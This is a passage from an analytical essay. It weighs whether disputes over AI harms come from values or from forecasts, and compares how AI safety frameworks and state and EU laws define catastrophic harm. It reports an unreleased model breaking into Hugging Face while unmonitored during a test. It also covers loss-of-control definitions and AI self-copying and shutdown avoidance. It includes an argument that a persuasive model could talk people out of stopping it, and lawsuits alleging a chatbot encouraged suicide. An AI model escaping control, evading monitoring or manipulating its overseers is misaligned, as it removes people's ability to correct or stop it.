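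| Forecast | 25.7 (10.7) | 47.8 (18.9) | 10.7 (12.1) |
| Factual | 19.0 (38.6) | 7.5 (33.8) | 6.9 (34.2) |
| Evaluative | 11.1 (16.6) | 6.7 (15.8) | 29.6 (25.6) |
| Definitional | 4.0 (5.5) | 0.2 (2.5) | 10.4 (4.1) |

### Extinction

The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligent system is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The models found three root disagreements between them: whether progress will be slow enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the past success of countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance. All three are about what would happen. As Koçak and colleagues point out, both men treat human extinction as unacceptable.

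An earlier experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute supports the same conclusion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in 2023 discussing the question and could challenge one another's views. Half were experts worried about AI. The other half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1 percent. By the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent.

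The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They seem to have cared about extinction to a similar degree. Many sceptics found their own low forecasts worrying, and one thought that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

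However, the study's design made this result likely. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people because they disagreed about a probability, and defined the catastrophe for them as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so participants had little chance to discover any disagreement about what counts as a catastrophe. Still, they spent weeks on each other's arguments and could summarise them well, so somebody would probably have noticed if a difference in values had been driving the forecasts.

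One question did leave room for participants to differ over what counts as harm. They forecast when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues note that not every participant would necessarily consider this a bad outcome. The description might fit a world in which people follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well, or one in which AI systems ignore people altogether. The forecasts do not show which of these worlds the participants would have considered harmful.

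The experiment also suggests that disputes about probability may not be easy to settle. One of the best questions the participants found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that knowing the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap between a sceptic and a worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Much of the remaining disagreement came from general assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

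### Jobs

Podcast guests disagreed about values least often when discussing employment, where nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Optimists commonly argued that earlier technologies had created new jobs to replace the old ones. Some pessimists replied that this would not happen again because AI can do cognitive work.

Individual pairs can be quite different from the average. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected automation to eliminate jobs. The models found four root disagreements between them. Economists could help with only two of these, which were causal: whether the gains would be widely shared, and whether the job losses would correct themselves without government action. The other two were about values: whether the transition was desirable on balance, and whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent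 action to help those it harms.

Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments about employment by theme, and one of the questions was whether freedom from work is a gain, or a loss of identity and purpose. Four speakers argued that losing a job takes away something that income and leisure cannot fully replace. The low evaluative share shows that guests rarely contradicted each other on such questions, but it does not show that they agreed.

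### AI companions

The values at stake were clearer when guests discussed AI and human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that talking to an AI can make people less lonely. She cited the company's finding that 80 percent of conversations made users feel better straight away. In another episode, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said that dating platforms were filling up with AI personas, and that he valued and preferred real human interaction.

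The models found three contradictions between Kuyda and Huberman, all about values. The two root disagreements were whether talking to an AI can be as valuable as talking to a person, and whether the emotional benefits of talking to an AI justify using it as a substitute. Koçak and colleagues interpret Huberman as accepting Kuyda's measurements but doubting that comfort from an artificial partner is the good she set out to measure.

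Many people hold that view, but it is less clear that Huberman does. He was not replying to Kuyda, and he was talking about dating, not loneliness in general. He might welcome a companion app for an isolated widower, and Kuyda might dislike fake profiles on a dating site as much as he does. To apply the fixed-probability test, suppose both accept that a companion relieves loneliness for years and leaves its users' human relationships unchanged. Huberman might still object, unless his real worry was that people would stop looking for human partners.

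The pessimistic argument about AI and relationships with the most speakers, five, was that AI companions will replace human partners, which is a causal claim that researchers can test. Causal disagreements were the largest group here too, at 42.3 percent of the roots. But evaluative and definitional disagreements, about what a good relationship is, together made up 40 percent, compared with 15 percent for existential risk and 7 percent for employment.

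The statistical support for this is thin. Among all disagreements, not only the roots, 33.4 percent were evaluative, against a base rate of 25.6 percent. The difference of 7.8 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.8 to +20.6, so it could easily be due to chance. The topic had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. The comparison with the base rate also tests only whether people contradict each other on values more often than their use of evaluative premises would predict. The evaluative share itself, about a third on this topic, is a more direct measure of how much of the argument is about values.

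### Values that go unstated

Speakers often take their values for granted. They left 42.5 percent of evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 9 percent of factual premises and 5 percent of forecasts. An analyst who relies on transcripts could mistake silence about values for agreement on them. Koçak and colleagues answer that their models recover the missing premises, and that the Forecasting Research Institute reached the same conclusion in a setting where participants had ample opportunity to state their values.

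The first answer is only partly convincing. A model recovers a premise by guessing what would make the argument coherent, and it is likely to choose a conventional value, such as that loneliness is a problem. It could therefore assign the same conventional premise to two speakers with unusual values, making them appear to agree. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared these with the models' summaries and did not check how the models classified disagreements. The evidence on classification is the agreement between DeepSeek and Claude. Both found a given conflict in roughly 70 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the topic, and when they did, they agreed on its type 83 to 87 percent of the time.

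More seriously, the method removes some valuation disputes before counting begins. The models dropped any pair of conclusions that one person could hold together, and were instructed to exclude differences of emphasis. This removed 18 percent of the pairs on existential risk, 63 percent on employment and 74 percent on relationships. Suppose one guest argues that companion apps relieve loneliness, and another that companies can exploit users' attachment to the apps. Both may be right and still disagree about which effect matters more. Stirling calls this kind of valuation dispute prioritisation, but the models would drop the pair.

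Sorting the arguments by topic has a similar effect. The method compares arguments only within a topic, so it misses the disagreement between a guest who thinks people should worry about layoffs instead of extinction and one who thinks the opposite. The method also gives every root disagreement in a pair the same weight, although a single one can decide the verdict, as the severity of covert persuasion did for assessors A and B.

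Finally, all the evidence comes from one podcast with a technically minded host. Scientists and technologists are used to defending forecasts and mechanisms. Office workers who have lost their jobs, or parents of teenagers with AI companions, might argue more about values.

### One score for harm

People can read the same words and differ widely about how harmful they are. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 members of the public to score 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (the greatest potential harm). They chose mostly borderline requests from more than 62,000 written by a language model, so the results do not show how much people disagree about ordinary ones. People disagreed, for example, about how harmful it was to ask which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm.

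The content of a request mattered most, explaining about 27 percent of the variation in scores. Raters tended to score requests involving direct dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm and crime, higher than those involving psychological or social harm. Raters' traits explained about 2 percent of the variation, or 7 percent when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher scores, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones.

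Raters who put more weight on power and authority, and less on benevolence, were more sensitive to sexual content but less sensitive to harm to children. These effects were small, but they suggest that part of the disagreement is systematic and not caused by careless rating. Li and colleagues conclude that safety systems should account for differences in people's values instead of averaging them out.

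Their data cannot show how much of the disagreement is about values, because each rater gave a single score that mixed likelihood with severity. Two people who think self-harm is equally terrible may score the self-harm question at 80 and 20 because the first imagines somebody in crisis and the second imagines a student writing an essay. People who have suffered abuse online may mind it more than others do, or may know better how often it happens. Separate scores for likelihood and severity would have distinguished these explanations.

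### A scale fixed in advance

A large survey of experts separated likelihood from severity, but did so by setting the severity levels in advance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated whichever of 24 kinds of AI risk they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

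An outcome counted as catastrophic, the top level of severity, if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. If companies and governments took no new measures, the experts on average gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks. They disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was.

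Because the levels were fixed, the experts' severity ratings could not reveal a disagreement about the levels. Suppose two experts both expect AI to help an authoritarian government make its rule permanent. One thinks this would be about as bad as a million deaths, and the other thinks it would be a hundred times worse. They would put the same number of points on "catastrophic" and appear to agree. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

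The scale also implies exchange rates between lives and money that few people would defend. A million deaths and $100 billion mark the same boundary, which values a death at $100,000. The top of the level below, "severe", is a million deaths or $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. One level further down, 99 casualties match $100 million, or about $1 million each. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial boundary for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some risks were already causing more damage than that each year. The change was sensible, but it altered which outcomes counted as catastrophic without changing what anyone expected to happen.

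The survey also asked experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, and no more than 27 percent chose any one risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed something experts cared about. The difference may also arise because every expert could choose any risk as a top concern, while only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity.

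The scale failed most clearly on the welfare of AI systems. It covered ten areas of harm, none of which allowed for an AI system as the victim. The instructions told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which they found difficult. When they considered who was responsible for this risk, they disagreed even about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people. Saeri and colleagues left the topic out of their main charts and warned against taking its low ratings as a sign that it was unimportant.

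### Are values secondary?

The evidence suggests that values are a secondary source of disagreement about human extinction. Two studies using quite different methods found that people were divided mainly by their forecasts and causal beliefs, and some of the sceptics thought even a 1 percent risk was too high. The same is probably true of other outcomes in which very many people die, although neither study examined those separately.

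The support is weaker for employment. Specialists who appear on a podcast argue mainly about how many jobs AI will replace and who will gain. People will gradually learn the answers, but they will still disagree about whether a comfortable life without work is a loss. Values could therefore make up a larger share of the argument in ten years than they do now, even if nobody's values change.

The view does not hold for AI companions. People already use them, so studies can measure their effects, but guests disagreed about what a good relationship is nearly as often as about causes. There is also no good evidence on harm to democracy or to AI systems themselves. The Delphi study assigned harm to democracy a place on its scale and had no suitable place for harm to AI systems, so it could not measure how much experts disagree about how bad either would be.

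## Which outcomes do current AI safety frameworks and laws count as catastrophic?

The Delphi study set the threshold for catastrophe for its experts at a million deaths or $100 billion. AI companies and lawmakers have set their own thresholds, which differ widely. Suppose someone uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent and kills 60 people with it. Under California law, a foreseeable and material risk of such an attack is a "catastrophic risk". But the attack would fall well short of "severe harm" in OpenAI's main safety framework, where the term starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

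Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) sets no numerical threshold for catastrophic harm. In its first footnote, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, and does not adopt any statute's definition. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm, also without numbers. OpenAI has two definitions. The one in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher minimum level of harm than the one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations.

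Those obligations come mainly from California, New York and the EU. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code concerns "systemic risks", and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the types that signatories must consider, which range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes.

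| Document | Harms covered | Numerical floor | Single-incident rule | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | None | None | Lesser harms, which other company policies address |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Death, grave injury, economic damage | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | None, but the harm must be immediate or beyond remedy | Harms that people could already cause with the tools of 2021; harms nobody can yet measure |
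| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm from cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation or loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes, for the numerical floor | None listed in the definition |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Severe and significant harm from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research or misaligned models | None | None | For misuse, harm that would occur without generative AI |
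| EU Code of Practice | Harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | None | None, but the harm must be able to spread at scale | Risks not specific to the most capable models |
| California, SB 53 | Death, serious injury, property damage | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | Yes | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |
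| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Yes | As in California, plus falls in the value of shares |

### Numbers for severity, words for probability

American aviation guidance sets numbers for both the severity and the probability of a catastrophic failure, while California and New York set a number only for severity. Both states also require the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but neither specifies how likely it must be. The two assessors who accepted a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people would agree that the attack is far above the floor of 50 deaths, but they could disagree about whether so small a chance is material.

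Neither California's nor New York's law bans models that pose a catastrophic risk. Both focus on transparency and reporting rather than restricting releases, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, so the statutory definition mainly determines which risks they have to write about, while they decide how much risk is too much.

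California and New York also require developers to report some harms that fall well below their definitions of "catastrophic". Developers must report any "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control over a frontier model that injures even one person. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

Avoiding numbers gives companies some flexibility. Because Anthropic relies on the plain meaning of "catastrophic", it can include outcomes that nobody could sensibly count in deaths or dollars. One of its capability thresholds, for example, concerns AI that could speed up research enough to cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons does include a benchmark, covering weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19.

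Outsiders can't easily check how a company applies a word like "severe" when its framework doesn't define it. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level", associated with severe harm, needs a safety case before a wide external release. A model that reaches only a "tracked capability level", associated with significant harm, needs a risk assessment but not a safety case. The glossary defines neither "severe" nor "significant", yet whether an attack that kills 500 people counts as one or the other could decide how much evidence Google DeepMind has to produce.

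Published evaluations of the frameworks make similar complaints about the rest of the process. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security standard, but finds the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls OpenAI's standard for safeguards "super vague" because a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk does not specify how much assurance would be enough. Both criticisms are fair, but they concern how much risk a company will accept, so a precise definition of harm would only partly address them.

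Anthropic concedes that organisations may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to judge developers' arguments. Until that happens, companies can also change their definitions quickly. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for novel weapons to more closely match the threat it was worried about (Anthropic, 2026). SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, along with a justification.

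### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Dividing the dollar amount in each floor by the number of people gives an implied exchange rate. California's is $1 billion / 50, or $20 million per person. The table compares this with the rates for three other floors, including the top level of the Delphi study. It uses the lowest figures consistent with OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions".

| Floor | People | Money | Money per person |
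|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law before amendment | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| California and New York now | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The highest rate, in dollars per person, is a thousand times the lowest. OpenAI's rate is very rough, since dividing $200 billion by 9,000 people gives $22 million, while dividing $900 billion by 2,000 people gives $450 million. The state laws and OpenAI's main framework count a serious or grave injury the same as a death, so their rates are per casualty.

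These rates should not be read as prices for a life. The floors are joined by "or", and each may have been set separately, one at an alarming number of casualties and the other at an alarming financial loss. California's law does not add the two kinds of harm together. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not count as catastrophic, because it falls short of both floors. If each death were valued at $20 million, the total would be $1.7 billion, well above the property floor.

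The rates affect which harms dominate a list. An event reaches OpenAI's floor for severe harm much sooner through deaths than through financial losses. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and hurt nobody would fall below that floor, even though the loss would be 50 times California's floor.

New York and California both lowered the number of people who must be harmed to meet their thresholds, but kept the alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage. According to Cooley, New York's law originally covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people, and the amended version lowered that number to more than 50. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that an early draft of SB 53 had also set the minimum at more than 100 people. The changes doubled the implied dollar value per person from about $10 million to $20 million, although lawmakers did not discuss such a rate. An attack that kills 75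 people would now meet the threshold but would not have met it before, even if its estimated probability stayed the same.

The thresholds also differ in the kinds of loss they count. The states count damage to tangible or intangible property, whereas OpenAI's main framework counts economic damage of any kind. New York specifies that a fall in share value is not a loss of property. If a model destroyed a listed company's data, that damage could count towards New York's billion-dollar threshold, but the shareholders' losses would not.

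Lost wages fit the states' definition even less well. If the 200,000 office workers in the earlier forecast had each earned $60,000 a year, their lost pay would come to $12 billion in the first year, 12 times the states' floor. But lost wages are hard to describe as damaged property, and the layoffs would come from thousands of separate decisions. In OpenAI's main framework, the loss would count as economic damage but would be too small. Each definition would therefore exclude the loss, which supports the assessor who wanted to release the model.

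### Harms that add up

The states count only casualties and losses "arising from a single incident", which leaves out harm that adds up to the same total over many incidents. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot, and that its advice contributes to the death of one in five million of them each year. That would be 100 deaths a year, twice the floor, but if each death came from a separate conversation, neither state would count the risk as catastrophic.

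Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over similar harms in October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. According to Tech Policy Press, the complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. Even if the states proved that more than 50 people had died from the alleged conduct, the deaths would have come from a series of incidents rather than a single one.

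For the deaths to count under SB 53, the model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Bad medical advice does not easily fit any of these, so most of the alleged harms would fall outside the definition even without the single-incident rule.

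There are good reasons for the rule. Any product that hundreds of millions of people use will contribute to some deaths, and without the rule a legislature might have to call every popular car or painkiller catastrophic. Investigators can also trace one large event to its cause more easily than they can separate a chatbot's influence from everything else in a person's life. Other laws still apply, since New York's act leaves existing legal duties and remedies intact, and the attorneys general could sue without a catastrophe having occurred.

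But the rule affects what the public learns. A large developer in California must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a frontier model. The law doesn't require this for deaths that accumulate slowly, so people may find out about them only through a lawsuit.

Neither statute defines "incident", so it is also unclear where one incident ends. If a developer releases a faulty update and the model recommends the same dangerous dose of a medicine to thousands of users, a lawyer could describe this as one incident with many victims or as thousands of incidents with one victim each. Stirling would call this a problem of partitioning, as with the limits on rocket launches.

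### Measurable, new and hard to undo

OpenAI's main framework has no single-incident rule, but the company fully tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for frontier AI to cause the harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, "net new" (people could not already cause it with the tools of about 2021), and "instantaneous or irremediable". Only the severity criterion is purely about how bad the outcome is.

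Two outcomes that each kill 5,000 people could be classified differently under OpenAI's five criteria. If an attacker releases a nerve agent in a city with a model's help, the outcome could meet all five. If a model's poor health advice shortens lives over ten years, the outcome might fail three, because evaluators would struggle to predict it from a test, people could already find bad health advice in 2021, and doctors and developers would have years to notice and correct the problem. Somebody who considers the two outcomes equally bad can still accept that OpenAI should treat them differently.

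The list can differ greatly from a ranking by severity. Few outcomes are worse than a nuclear attack, but OpenAI places nuclear and radiological threats among its "research categories", which are for risks that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The company's other framework gives some of the reasons, which are that weapon designers need materials that are hard to obtain and that evaluators cannot fully study the threat without classified information. The first reason is about probability and the second about measurement, and neither is a reason to think a nuclear explosion would be less harmful than a plague.

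The criteria make sense for setting capability thresholds, because an ability that nobody can measure can't be tested, and holding a model back is less urgent if society can correct the harm as it develops. The same reasoning supported restricting persistent chemicals, which a government cannot recall once they are in the water.

However, if a company lists only harms it can measure, it may leave one off because no test for it exists, and then put little effort into developing a test because the harm isn't on the list. British ministries made a similar mistake with stray oilseed rape when they used an administrative boundary to decide which studies to fund. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by promising to develop threat models and measurements for the risks in its research categories, but it makes no such promise for harms that aren't in its tracked or research categories.

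### Different starting points

Each document uses a different baseline for novelty. For help with known biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google compares misuse of its models with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a team without the model's help would have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists, assuming the team had access to the best AI models of 2023. California law disregards information available in much the same form from sources other than foundation models, the broad category of AI models that includes all frontier models.

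These baselines are useful because they stay fixed. If a company compared each model with the previous one, every release could seem to add only a little danger even as the total grew. Regulators of genetically modified crops had this problem when they compared each new crop with the most intensive farming they already tolerated.

Google DeepMind may apply a moving baseline at a later stage, by considering what rival models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under its framework, if a similarly capable model with few safeguards is already public, Google considers the extra risk from releasing its own model to be probably low.

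Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1 in 10,000 without generative AI, 3 in 10,000 now that a rival has released a poorly protected model, and 3.1 in 10,000 if Google releases its own. After Google's release, the chance would be 2.1 in 10,000 higher than without generative AI, but only 0.1 in 10,000 higher than with the rival's model alone. Both figures are correct, and the second better shows what Google's decision would change. But if 20 companies reason this way in turn and each adds 0.1 in 10,000, together they add 2 in 10,000, about as much as the first rival did, even though none would call its own contribution significant.

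The two sides may agree on every forecast but disagree about what a company is responsible for. This could look like a dispute about probability because they quote different numbers.

### Is losing control a harm?

Suppose an AI system copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control, and a year later it has hurt nobody and destroyed nothing. One person may call this a narrow escape, while another may think harm has already occurred because people have lost authority over a powerful system.

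Under California law, evading control is one of three kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, but only if the specified casualties or losses would follow from it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists loss of control as a systemic risk in its own right and defines it partly as an inability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Google tracks models that might significantly undermine human control and, like OpenAI, does not attach a number of casualties to this threshold.

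In its policy, Anthropic asks developers to argue that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The event to avoid is itself a rise in probability. If sabotage increased the chance of a catastrophe with a severity of 1,000,000 by two percentage points, the expected-harm formula would give the sabotage a severity of 20,000. As with covert persuasion, two assessors could then give it different scores only because their forecasts differ.

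In 2026, during a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI then paused training for about two weeks and made continuous monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars is below every numerical floor in the table, but it can still be good evidence that a worse event is possible.

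OpenAI also announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, citing the breach and signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing threshold and concluded that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's reasons for the rewrite are about what models can do, and do not suggest that it had changed its mind about which outcomes are severe.

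### The case for a short list

Developers defend their narrow definitions mainly as a way to focus their efforts. OpenAI sets a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and addresses other concerns through its usage rules and research on social effects. Google likewise describes its framework as a complement to wider company practices.

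The argument has some force. A safety team that had to write a full threshold for every complaint about a chatbot would have less time for biological weapons, where a mistake could kill far more people. Severe and lesser harms may also need different remedies. A company might delay a release to address a severe harm but only change how the product answers certain questions to address a lesser one.

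Lawmakers also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Deaths that a smaller model helped cause would fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, however many there were. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

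Politics probably shaped SB 53's definition too. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models, and then commissioned a report on how to regulate them. SB 53 followed that report, and an analysis for the California Assembly describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Its definition had to be acceptable to both legislators and a reluctant governor, so it may reflect their bargaining more than anyone's considered view of harm.

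A state that passes a narrow law on catastrophe may still regulate other harms from AI. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that New York's act is unusual in dealing with catastrophe. It is better to judge the act as one part of this larger body of law.

The same defence is weaker for a company. A state that leaves discrimination out of one statute can put it in another, and courts will enforce both. When a company leaves a harm out of its safety framework, another team may still address it, but the company's commitment to hold back a model until safeguards are ready does not cover it. The company has decided for its users which harms are important enough for that commitment.

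### Can a violation of rights have a threshold?

The EU's definition is the broadest because it includes fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and protection from discrimination. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk can arise from effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. Signatories to the Code must identify such risks and then ensure that those from their models "are acceptable" (*AI Act Documents*). The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) specifies that the chapter does not apply to the AI systems that other companies build with them.

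The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in 2025 that interference with fundamental rights does not fit a scheme of probability and severity. If a government used an AI model to read the private messages of ten million people without any of them ever noticing or suffering any consequence, the probability of interference would be 1, but its severity would be hard to state because there would be no injuries or losses to count. A European court would instead ask whether the surveillance had a basis in law, served a legitimate aim, and was necessary and proportionate to that aim.

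If the answers are no, the surveillance is unlawful even if it affects only one person. A government can't defend it by showing that the average effect was small or that it violated fewer people's rights than some limit allowed. The family that had to leave its village for a reservoir was making the same kind of objection. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, can properly answer a critic by showing that a failure is improbable enough.

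European lawmakers nevertheless chose the scheme Yeung criticises. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and applies this definition to rights as well as to health and safety. The Delphi study's severity scale also included rights.

A regulator could go further and set a numerical limit. For example, it might require that a model screening job applications reject qualified women at a rate no more than two percentage points above the rate for qualified men. Evaluators could test this more easily than a general promise to respect equality. Severity also matters in the law on rights, since a judge deciding whether an interference is proportionate must consider how serious it is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible.

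But somebody has to choose the two-point limit, and a woman whom the model rejects because of her sex has a complaint even if the overall gap is only one point. A threshold for rights therefore works better as a trigger for investigation than as a permitted amount of violation. A regulator would investigate a three-point gap, but a one-point gap would not prove that the company had treated every applicant lawfully. This use of thresholds is compatible with much of Yeung's objection, but not with letting a company declare the remaining risk acceptable.

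OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which attempts to meet the Code's requirements, covers four systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, including election interference. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the first three. But it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation, the risk most closely tied to political rights, and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand.

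## Why do some frameworks treat persuasion as a severe risk and others not?

OpenAI had a more detailed method for judging manipulation in 2023 than it has now. The first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked persuasion as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that can act on their own. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, and OpenAI worried that a model could make it almost effortless. It therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

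| Level | The model can match | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | A newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with a typical person | Help for scams, biased journalism and political campaigns |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest | Control of nation-states, theft of secrets, interference with democracy |

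Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated high after the company added safeguards, or continue developing one that still rated critical. The definitions of the levels did not mention whether a model's arguments were true, or whether people knew it was trying to persuade them.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework entirely, whereas it made nuclear weapons a research category. It said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without specifying which of the five criteria for tracked risks they failed, and did not claim that its models had turned out to be unpersuasive. It added that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole, such as laws on marking the origin of AI-generated content, which it was supporting in Florida and California. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025),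 OpenAI would now address persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and through investigations of misuse.

### Criticism of the change

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, includes several critics' reactions to the decision. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and elsewhere, objected that it ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, said it was a mistake to make the change while models were becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, though the article gives no evidence of this. Miranda Bogen of the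 Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would downgrade risks just as their models came closer to posing them.

The most detailed objection came from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He guessed that persuasion had failed the last of the five criteria, which requires a harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. He accepted the reason for that criterion, which is that people can often deal with a slow harm after it starts. But he argued that a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of stopping it and convince them that it was not especially persuasive. The harm might then become irreversible even if it developed slowly.

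An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the change in comments to Goldman and Kahn. He thought OpenAI could reasonably use its terms of service against malicious persuasion, which is hard to test for before release and more ambiguous than a chemical attack. OpenAI does not seem to have answered its critics, so its case rests on the reasons it gave at the time.

### Google DeepMind and the EU

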